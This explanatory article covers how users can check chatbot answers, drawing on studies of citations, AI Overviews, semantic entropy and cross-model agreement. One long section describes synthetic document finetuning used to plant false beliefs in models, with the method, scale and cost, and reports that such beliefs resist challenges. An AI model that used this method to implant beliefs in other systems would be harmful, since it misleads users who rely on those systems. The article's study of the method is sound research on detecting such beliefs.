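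Li and Aral found the same effect in a much larger sample. Links raised trust in AI answers just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The results probably differ because of the task. Kim's participants had to settle a factual question and could click through to a real source, whereas the other two experiments mainly measured how much people trusted what they read. Citations can therefore help people who use them, but merely seeing citations may make people more trusting for no good reason.

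Outside experiments, few people click on the sources an answer cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, the summary it places above many search results, people clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits. The figure is approximate, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the result pages some days after the searches, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of the claims in these summaries. Because so few readers open the cited pages, hardly any are in a position to notice.

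People also clicked on ordinary results less often when the page had a summary, in 8 percent of visits compared with 15 percent for pages without one. This comparison alone doesn't show that the summaries caused the difference, since Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how Google's AI summaries affect clicks in a field experiment. They recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension, which removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that would normally have produced a summary, people who didn't see it clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search, while those who saw it clicked 0.38, or 38 percent fewer. An updated abstract, Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, puts the drop at 39.8 percent.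 Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches.

People mostly visit websites to find something out rather than to test what they have just read, so some lost clicks would not have been deliberate checks. But someone who opens two recipes for a sponge will see 350°F whether or not they doubted the summary. Such accidental corrections become rarer when people click less.

### Why absorbed claims are the hardest to spot

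In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had come across invented or false output from a language model, and another 14 percent weren't sure. Among those who had, 58 percent named poor content quality as the main sign, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. People can only report the errors they caught, so the survey describes errors that were easier to notice. An answer that contains an absorbed false claim can be well written, and its tone is the same in the false part as in the rest.

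The experiments provide little direct evidence about this case. In their 2026 study, Nahar and colleagues gave the models the correct answer and asked them to write a false one. This is useful in an experiment because the researchers know exactly what is wrong, but nothing suggests that the models treated the false answers as true. Kim and colleagues also prepared their wrong answers in advance. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral compared true and false answers in their studies of trust.

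Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing whether readers notice absorbed false claims, because they used mistakes that the models made on their own when answering exam questions. Some of these mistakes may have come from absorbed claims and others from faulty reasoning, but the researchers did not sort them by cause. A more direct test would be to implant a chosen false claim in a model, as Slocum and colleagues have done, and count how often readers catch it in the model's answers.

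The 450°F oven might make that test too easy. Anyone who bakes would object to it, because it contradicts nearly every cookbook. A model is more likely to pick up a false claim that many web pages repeat, and its readers have been reading the same web. The academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues accepted answers that fitted what they already knew. Someone who believes a popular misconception will find nothing odd in an answer that repeats it, and is more likely to check a correct one.

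## What questioning the chatbot can reveal

Reading an answer closely rarely shows whether it is true, but a user can also ask the chatbot more questions. This works fairly well for catching confabulations and false premises, but badly for catching false claims the model has absorbed. The chatbot will usually confirm such a claim, and users can easily mistake that for a successful check. The main exceptions are asking the chatbot to consult outside evidence and asking a different model.

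### Asking again in a fresh chat

The easiest check is to ask the same question in a new conversation. In the old one, the first answer is part of the text the chatbot continues, so the chatbot tends to repeat it. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a model with no settled answer will often give a different one each time.

Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. They ask a model the same question ten times and use a second language model to sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The score is

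H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. The main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simply counting answers works about as well, so anyone with a chat window and some patience can calculate the score.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for the birthday of an obscure politician. It answers May 3 four times, June 12 three times, October 9 twice and January 30 once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four terms of the sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. H is therefore about 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

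| How ten answers split | H (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| All different | 2.30 |

A chatbot that answers 450°F ten times scores 0, and so does one that answers 350°F ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model's outputs are "systematically bad".

Long answers need to be split into separate claims before they are compared, because two essays on the same subject may differ only in which points they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and asked new questions about each one. A user can do the same on a small scale by asking again about the one date or figure that matters.

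*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the blind spot. The researchers picked out wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 further attempts. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts. The first result is almost true by definition, since the researchers selected those errors because they never varied.

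More worryingly, they found that across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors but roughly as many consistent ones, or even slightly more. If that trend continues, asking again will catch a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes.

The share of errors that are consistent depends on the model and the questions. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that a small Llama model gave ten identical outputs for about 12 percent of the questions it got wrong. The true share must be higher, because that count leaves out cases where the model repeated the same wrong answer in different words.

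### Rewording the question without its premise

A user can check for a false premise by asking about the assumption separately, preferably with a question that does not suggest an answer. For example, "What temperature does a sponge cake need?" is better than "Is 450°F right for a sponge cake?", but either is better than asking how long to bake the cake at 450°F.

The wording of a question can make a big difference to whether a model catches a false claim. When Guo and colleagues built false claims into their questions, Llama 3.1 70B accepted the claim in 57 percent of its answers, GPT-4 in 37 percent and OpenAI's o1 in 26 percent. Yet the same Llama model judged 82 percent of claims correctly when the researchers asked directly whether they were true, so it often had the right answer available when it accepted a false claim. The researchers also asked whether each claim was false, in case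 a model tended to say yes to everything. A careful user can ask both questions.

Newer chatbots seem better at rejecting false premises. In the NPR test that Huo reports, researchers asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, so it is still worth the few seconds to ask a neutral question.

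Rewording a question can also uncover a correct answer that the model gives only some of the time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly, reworded them without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. At least one attempt produced the correct answer in 62 percent of cases, while none did in 36 percent. About ten rewordings were enough to sort most of the errors into these two groups.

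When rewording a question could correct an error, typically only about one rewording in six or eight produced the right answer, so a user who went with the majority would still have been wrong. Ten rewordings can show that the chatbot has no settled answer, but not which of its answers to believe.

Kim, Gal and colleagues call the 36 percent "confabulations", which is close to the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. The 36 percent includes absorbed false claims, which the model repeats however the question is worded. It also includes facts the model never learned, for which it may invent a new wrong answer every time.

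### Asking how sure it is

The same experiment suggests a simple way to separate those two. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain cut the share of errors that stayed both wrong and confident under every rewording from 36 to 4 percent. Nearly all the rest produced at least one answer that expressed uncertainty. Most of the persistent errors were therefore gaps in what the model had learned, and it could indicate this when instructed to. A user who asks only once should expect somewhat weaker results, because the experiment counted an expression of uncertainty in any of the attempts.

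Absorbed claims are most likely to be among the remaining 4 percent. The invitation had failed for these errors, and seven automatic detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them.

Users can also ask the chatbot directly whether its answer is true. Tan and colleagues tested a version of this by measuring the probability the model gave to the word "True". On errors that never varied, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the model and the questions, which was better than semantic entropy on the same errors. Users would probably do worse, because they see only the chatbot's words and not the probability.

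Large commercial models can be just as consistent when they are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each. On average the model agreed with itself 94 percent of the time, but its most common answer was right for only 58 percent of the questions. A smaller Claude model got 63 percent, but a difference of about two questions means little. Even in a test this small, the gap between 94 and 58 percent is too large to dismiss. Many of the mistakes were probably errors of reasoning rather than absorbed claims, but a user who took consistency as a measure of reliability would have been badly misled either way.

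### Testing questions on planted claims

To study how other questions affect an absorbed claim, researchers need a model they know has absorbed one. Slocum and colleagues made such models with synthetic document finetuning, further training on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

For each claim, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, including background and supporting reasons. A language model then proposed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It came up with ideas for individual documents, then wrote and revised each document. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate.

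They planted 24 false claims this way, usually one per model, in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Conceivable events from before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
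| Blatant falsehoods | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The models used most of these claims in tasks that never mentioned them. One claim was that stock traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the model built this theory into its code. It also recommended the theory to a committee redesigning a finance degree. In support, it cited an invented discoverer, an invented study at Oxford and a hedge fund whose predictions had supposedly become up to 23 percent more accurate.

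Asking "Why?" or "What is the evidence?" is a poor test of a claim when the chatbot answers from memory, because the model learned the arguments from the same documents as the claim. Even named researchers and precise percentages may come from the same bad source.

Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified answers by whether they fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so their percentages cover only answers that clearly fitted one or the other.

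### Asking for a second look at the evidence

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question. In Huo's article, he suggests the wording "look at the evidence, look at the sources, give me a summary". He says the second response is usually better and that asking for it is almost always worthwhile. His advice comes from long experience, and the article includes no figures on how often it works.

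Asking a chatbot to reconsider its answer makes most sense when it can search the web. Without search, the second attempt draws on the same weights as the first, so a model that has absorbed the 450°F claim will produce reasons for it. A search may bring new pages into the conversation, and Slocum and colleagues have evidence that this matters.

In a test described in their appendix, the researchers set up the model as an agent with a search tool and showed it a result containing a detailed, authoritative account of the truth. The model became much less likely to endorse the planted claims. They then reversed the test by giving the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the false claims, a search result that supported them. For most kinds of claim, it switched to the false version about as readily as the other models had switched to the truth.

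The model's answers followed the text it had just been given, whichever side that text supported. Search results affected the answers most, and statements in the model's standing instructions affected them least. Evidence supplied by a user fell in between, and had more effect when the user presented it with more authority.

Asking the chatbot to check its answer again helps only if the new search finds reliable pages. If the question is what temperature to bake a cake at, almost any search will find recipes that use 350°F, and the chatbot will probably correct itself. For a rumour that only propaganda sites have covered, a second search may replace a correct "I can't confirm this" with a confident falsehood. It helps to check whether the chatbot did search again, and which pages it found.

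Users can also paste in a passage from a cookbook or an official website. If the chatbot then changes its answer, the change is weak evidence that the new answer is right, because the chatbot might well have changed its answer to match the blog that recommends 450°F. The reason to trust the new answer is that it comes from the cookbook or official website.

### Challenging it

Arguing with the chatbot did much less than showing it evidence. Slocum and colleagues tried three kinds of challenge on their models.

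First, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely reduced its reliance on the planted claims. One model had learned the false claim that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. Despite the warning, the model replied that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent "according to verified information".

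Then they showed each model an answer containing its planted claim and asked what was wrong with it. The models mostly stood by plausible claims. The Kansas model objected to a detail about when an abortion ban took effect, but still repeated that the amendment had passed. Models rejected blatantly false claims much more often. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

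Finally, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the planted claim over four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. The models again held to most of the claims, and often tried to persuade Claude. The researchers also confronted the models with well-established facts that conflicted with the planted claim. The models often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and accepted both the fact and the claim. A user who gets that kind of answer to a plain contradiction should check the claim in another source.

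For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put the false claims in the original model's instructions instead of training it on them. That model also used the claims in its work, but often dropped them when challenged. A challenge can therefore expose a claim that came from the conversation, such as a false premise or a statement in an uploaded document, but may miss one absorbed in training.

Asking for a critique seems to be the best way to challenge a chatbot's answer. It worked somewhat better when the researchers said that a different model had written the text, so it may help to paste the answer into a new chat and present it as someone else's. This mostly catches blatant errors, which a knowledgeable reader might have noticed anyway. Chatbots also give up correct answers to agree with the user, so backing down doesn't prove that the first answer was wrong.

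### Asking it to think for longer

Many chatbots now offer a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This helps when the model has the right facts but makes a mistake in arithmetic or logic. It is less clear that it helps when the model has one of the facts wrong.

Slocum and colleagues tested this with six planted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason. They asked it to reason in up to 30 steps, to analyse more deeply, or to imagine it had up to a working day. They also forced it to write a set amount of text, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. Each time, they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. None of these methods consistently weakened the planted claims.

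In the cake example, the model's reasoning included both temperatures and the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was 450°F. If a chatbot displays its reasoning, the rejected option may therefore be the right one. Models switched between the true and false versions partway through their reasoning in no more than about a tenth of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth when the false claim was blatant, but more often towards the falsehood when it was plausible.

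These results may not hold for the latest models, which reason for much longer than 1,200 tokens. Slocum and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers have trained some of them to check recalled claims for errors. The models may also search the web while reasoning, and the pages they find could correct a false claim that longer reasoning alone did not.

### Asking in another language

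Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in models using only English documents, then asked about the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models gave the false answer as often as they had in English. Getting the same answer in two languages is therefore only weak evidence that it is true.

A different answer is more informative. It may mean the chatbot is confabulating, or the text it learned from differs between the languages, as with the political questions that Waight and colleagues studied. The user still has to find out which answer is right, and can start by comparing the sources the chatbot finds in each language.

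### Asking about surprising beliefs

When Slocum and colleagues asked the models in their experiments whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. If this worked on ordinary chatbots, anyone could ask one to list the false claims it had absorbed.

The success with planted claims almost certainly doesn't extend to false claims absorbed from the web, because it came from a quirk of the training documents. The language model that wrote those documents kept describing the planted claims as surprising or unexpected, using such words far more often than ordinary web pages do. The models trained on them learned this description along with the claims. Web pages that repeat a false claim as common knowledge don't describe it that way.

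Another test supports this conclusion. The researchers told some models that they had recently learned something false, told others that they had recently learned something true, and asked each what it was. Both groups named the planted claim at similar rates. The claim came up because intensive training had made its subject prominent, not because the models could tell it was false. Adding ordinary web pages and a special marker to the training documents made it come up much less often. Slocum and colleagues advise anyone who builds models for testing auditing methods to check for such giveaways first.

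### Are planted claims like ordinary ones?

All of these findings about how a chatbot responds to challenges and evidence come from claims that researchers planted on purpose. They wanted the claims to persist, and they refined their method on the same Llama model they used for most of the tests. A model that picks up a false claim from the web learns it under different conditions.

Planted claims are much more concentrated than false claims on the web. The 40,000 planted documents agree with each other and come at the very end of the model's training. On the web, a false claim is usually scattered among pages that contradict it, and the model is trained on a great deal of other text afterwards. The model typically began to absorb the planted claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

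Other results make it seem more likely that models absorb false claims in ordinary training. Models absorbed the planted claims about equally well whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. The researchers also added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. Models then absorbed the blatant claims less strongly, but the notice had little effect on the others. A model that learns false claims from documents labeled this way is unlikely to be very selective about an anonymous blog.

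The best predictor of success in planting a false claim was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer, which accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The most plausible planted claims were also hard to distinguish from true ones inside the model. Plausible claims are also the most likely to circulate on the web uncorrected.

The experiments are therefore probably a fair guide to false claims that few people have disputed, but they may exaggerate how firmly a chatbot holds to a popular myth. A model trained on many pages that repeat a myth has probably also been trained on some that debunk it, and asking for a critique could lead it to give those arguments. The experiments did not test this directly.

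### Asking a different model

Asking Claude or Gemini would easily expose a false claim that researchers had planted in one copy of Llama. Ordinary false claims are harder to expose this way, because different companies train their models on much of the same web text. How well the check works depends on how often two models make the same mistake.

Asking a model again can't detect a mistake it repeats every time, but asking a different model may. Tan and colleagues give the most encouraging figure. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from another company, consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that when one small model kept repeating an answer, other models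 disagreed more if the answer was wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives less comforting figures, based on 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

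These results are compatible. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those the second model got right. Multiple-choice questions also push models towards the same mistake, because question writers design the wrong options to be tempting. An open question allows more wrong answers. The figure from Tan and colleagues is more relevant to someone asking a second chatbot an open question, although it comes from one pair of older models answering quiz and science questions.

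Chatbots are much less reliable on some subjects than others. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172. If their errors had been independent, each model would have had to answer almost half the questions wrong to produce that many shared errors. The models were probably relying on the same incomplete literature, and a user who compared their answers to those 172 questions would have seen no disagreement.

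Different models' judgements and estimates also overlap a great deal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some overlap is unavoidable in forecasting, because everyone tends to get an unexpected result wrong, but the paper puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

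*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) makes it possible to work out what a second opinion is worth. When 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of two answers from different models 0.59. If the errors of N answers have a correlation of r, averaging them is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

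independent answers. Two answers from the same model are therefore worth about 1.05 independent answers, and two from different models about 1.26. Even 30 answers with the correlation found between different models would be worth only 1.65. These were difficult estimates rather than simple facts, but they show why ten chatbots are not ten witnesses.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If one chatbot answers 450°F and another 350°F, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to check. Agreement is less reassuring the more errors the models share. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are false, and a second chatbot agrees with 80 of the 90 true ones. If it repeats only one of the false answers, 1 of the 81 answers they agree on is false, or about 1 percent. If it repeats six, 6 of 86 are false, or 7 percent, which is not much better than the first chatbot's 10 percent.

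It helps to ask a second model from a different company an open question, without mentioning the first answer. If both chatbots search the web, it also helps to compare their sources, because two answers based on the same blog count as only one source.

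## Whether a cited page supports the claim

A citation leads to text that the chatbot didn't write, which is better to check than another answer from the chatbot. Checking a citation takes up to five steps: confirming that the page exists, that it is the page the answer names, that it contains the claim, that it makes the claim as strongly as the answer does, and that it is reliable. A citation can fail at any step, and the failures look quite different.

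### Finding the page

A chatbot that writes references from memory may combine a believable title, a real journal and a plausible list of authors into a reference for an article that doesn't exist. In an early audit, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and looked up all 115 references in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open access journals. They also checked the details of each reference, since a reference to a real article can still contain errors. A user can do the same by searching for the title and comparing the authors, journal and year.

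Newer chatbots still invent references. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit, published in April 2026, that asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 health questions each. None gave a fully accurate list of references. The median completeness score was 40 percent, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. This score measures how complete the references were, so it doesn't mean that 60 percent of them were invented.

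The researchers ran those tests in February 2025, using questions they wrote to push chatbots towards misinformation. About half of the answers themselves were problematic, but the researchers acknowledge that their questions may have exaggerated that share.

*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested later models on questions about a skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 consistently gave references, but the share that were invented ranged from 18 to 50 percent for ChatGPT and from 10 to 58 percent for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions. Missing references leave a user with less to check, but invented ones are worse because they look like evidence to anyone who doesn't search for them.

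Web search should make invented references much rarer, since the addresses come from a search engine, but the link may still lead to the wrong page. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of ChatGPT Search that found confident misattribution in most of the cases tested. Comparing the publisher, title and date on the page with those in the answer can help catch such errors.

### Finding the claim on the page

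The quickest way to find a claim on a long page is to search for a number or name from the answer, because the chatbot has probably reworded everything else. Xu and colleagues collected examples from Google's AI Overviews that show what can go wrong.

One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. The claim may well have been true, but the cited pages didn't support it. Another said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In a third case, the cited pages differed on whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024, and the overview gave only one of the dates.

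A user who finds the right number on a cited page also has to read the surrounding sentences, because the number may refer to something else. An overview said that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but one of its sources gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. Similarly, a search for "450" on a baking site might lead to the instructions for pizza.

A page can also make a weaker claim than the answer does. A blog that says some bakers start a cake at 450°F and then turn the oven down doesn't support the statement that cakes need 450°F. Words such as "may", "some" and "up to" are easy to lose in a summary, and it's hard to notice they're missing without reading the original.

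### How often Google's summaries fail the check

Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7 percent of them, and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers had another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into atomic claims, each containing one checkable statement. The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims:

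| What the model found in the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Pages that disagreed with each other | 1.4% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The researchers count the last three rows, which total 11.0 percent, as unsupported. In 4.1 percent of cases the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted over it, and in 7.0 percent the claim was missing from the text the researchers had retrieved.

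Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with the model on 98. Both of its mistakes favored Google. A larger uncertainty is that the researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, so the model could not find claims that appeared only there. If those sites supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent.

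Pages cited for weather forecasts also caused problems, because they often changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48 percent of claims in the climate category, which consisted largely of weather queries, passed the check. On the other hand, a strict reader might not accept the second row of the table as support. One example the researchers gave the model paired a claim that a phone had an improved camera with a page that mentioned only "several hardware upgrades". Counting such cases as failures would raise the unsupported share to 15.4 percent.

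Xu and colleagues also scored the cited websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters gets 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for links on the first page of search results. But half of those first-page links led to social media and other sites with little editorial control. The top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources.

The researchers conclude that the quality of the sources and the support for the claims are largely independent, so better sources alone would not solve the problem. They don't give a correlation coefficient, and their averages by topic suggest some connection. Science, business, health and politics scored well on both measures, and shopping scored badly on both. Even in health, the topic with the best support, about 5 percent of claims failed the check, so readers still need to check what a cited page says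 when the site is respected.

### What 11 percent means for one answer

The average overview contained about 13 claims. If each had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78

or 78 percent. The actual figure was lower. Xu and colleagues found full support for 41.9 percent of overviews, which leaves about 58 percent with at least one unsupported claim.

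Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. The errors also cluster. Overviews with at least one unsupported claim had about 2.5 on average, and 64 overviews had no supported claims. A user who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

Finding a citation that supports its claim reveals less about the rest of the answer than finding one that doesn't. If one of an answer's 13 claims is unsupported, someone who checks three at random has only a 23 percent chance of finding it. It makes more sense to check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as the dose in an answer about a medicine.

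A check also applies only to the answer that was checked. When the same query produced overviews on different days, their sets of links were identical in only 0.24 percent of comparisons. Anyone who plans to check an answer later therefore needs to save both the text and the links.

### Whether supported medical answers are more accurate

The overviews did much worse in a test with longer, harder medical questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 questions into Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4 percent of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' criteria for a good answer.

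The researchers checked the citations with HallOumi, a model trained to compare statements with source documents. It found support for 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could check. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

HallOumi was stricter than people. Of 100 statements that two people judged by hand, they considered 67 supported, and HallOumi recognised 51 of these, which gives it a sensitivity of 0.761. It rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a specificity of 0.909. Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to estimate the true share of supported statements:

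(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the true figure could plausibly be from 45 to 69 percent. Even 69 percent is far below the 89 percent that Xu and colleagues found.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams counted. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for that statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. If Google links the supporting page to a different sentence, the statement passes only the looser test. The two studies also used different questions and checking models. A reader who clicks the link next to a sentence is applying the stricter test, so they can expect many citations to fail on a complicated medical question.

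About a fifth of the content in the overviews consisted of factual claims without a citation to check. Nine percent of overviews cited nothing at all, and this rose to 18 percent for questions that the researchers classed as high risk, which included possible emergencies.

Agnoli and colleagues then asked whether better-supported answers were also more accurate. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria, which award points for content a good answer should include and deduct points for wrong or harmful content. The overviews earned 39.3 percent of the available points for accuracy and completeness.

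The share of supported statements was almost unrelated to this score, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures put the answers in the same order. Source quality, measured with two standard checklists for health websites, was also nearly unrelated to the score, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.05. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with citations.

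This doesn't mean that a user can ignore whether the page supports the claim. Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and comparing an answer's statements with a page does not measure what the answer left out. Errors by the two grading models would also make a real relationship look weaker. The model may have written its answers mainly from its weights, so that the citations had little to do with them, but the researchers could not test this.

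A medical answer can therefore have good citations and still leave out the most important warning. It helps to read the whole relevant section of the cited page, not just the sentence that matches the answer. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also listed inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22 percent of the overviews made at least one of them.

### Whether the page is reliable

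Even when a cited page contains the claim, the user still has to judge whether the page is reliable. This matters most on subjects that attract misinformation. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots with 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries.

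The researchers ran the test in the second half of 2025 with web search turned on. Some of their prompts came from an imaginary fact-checker and others from someone who believed the claim. They used a language model to decide whether the cited pages supported each factual statement, and took most of their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Their main results were:

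| Chatbot | Statements with support from any cited page | Statements with support from a credible page | Rated sources that were credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 77% | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 81% | 86% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 74% | 72% | 80% | 4% |

GPT-5 came close to Perplexity in the first column but was about four times as likely to cite a disinformation site. It cited about 20 sources per conversation, compared with Perplexity's 6, which gave it more chances to include a bad one. A long list of sources also takes longer to check, though it may look thorough.

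Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in the four chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. Roughly three-quarters were connected to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network. Qwen Chat seldom cited unreliable pages, but when it did, those pages supported around 60 percent of the statements in its answers. A user who checked only whether the cited page contained each claim would have accepted most of the statements in those answers.

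When GPT-5 switched to its slower thinking mode, 86 percent of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70 percent otherwise. But it switched automatically, in only about a tenth of conversations, and the questions that triggered the mode may have had better sources available.

These chatbots also had an advantage because fact-checkers had written about every claim in the test, which isn't true of many everyday questions. The two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89 percent of conversations. The chatbots did worst on local claims, where credible pages supported only 53 to 67 percent of their statements. When no fact-checker has examined a claim, the user has to do more to judge the source.

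### What the built-in tools compare

Most of the tools chatbots offer for checking sources only help the user find the page. ChatGPT puts citations in the text of answers that use search, and desktop users can hover over one for a preview. In *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users to open the source themselves, check that it supports the answer and look at its date.

The separate list of sources can be harder to find. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported that ChatGPT's Sources button sometimes appeared only inside a menu labelled "More actions".

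Gemini also shows links within its answers and in a side panel. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes these as sources and "related content", which may include public websites, uploaded files or the user's own emails. A related page might support the answer, contradict it or only cover the same subject.

Highlighted passages save more time because the user doesn't have to search a long document. The assistant described in Adobe's *Review citations and source content* opens the cited file and highlights the relevant text. Some links in Google's AI Overviews contain a snippet of the passage that Google meant to cite. The user still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, and should read beyond the highlighting because a warning or exception may come in the next paragraph.

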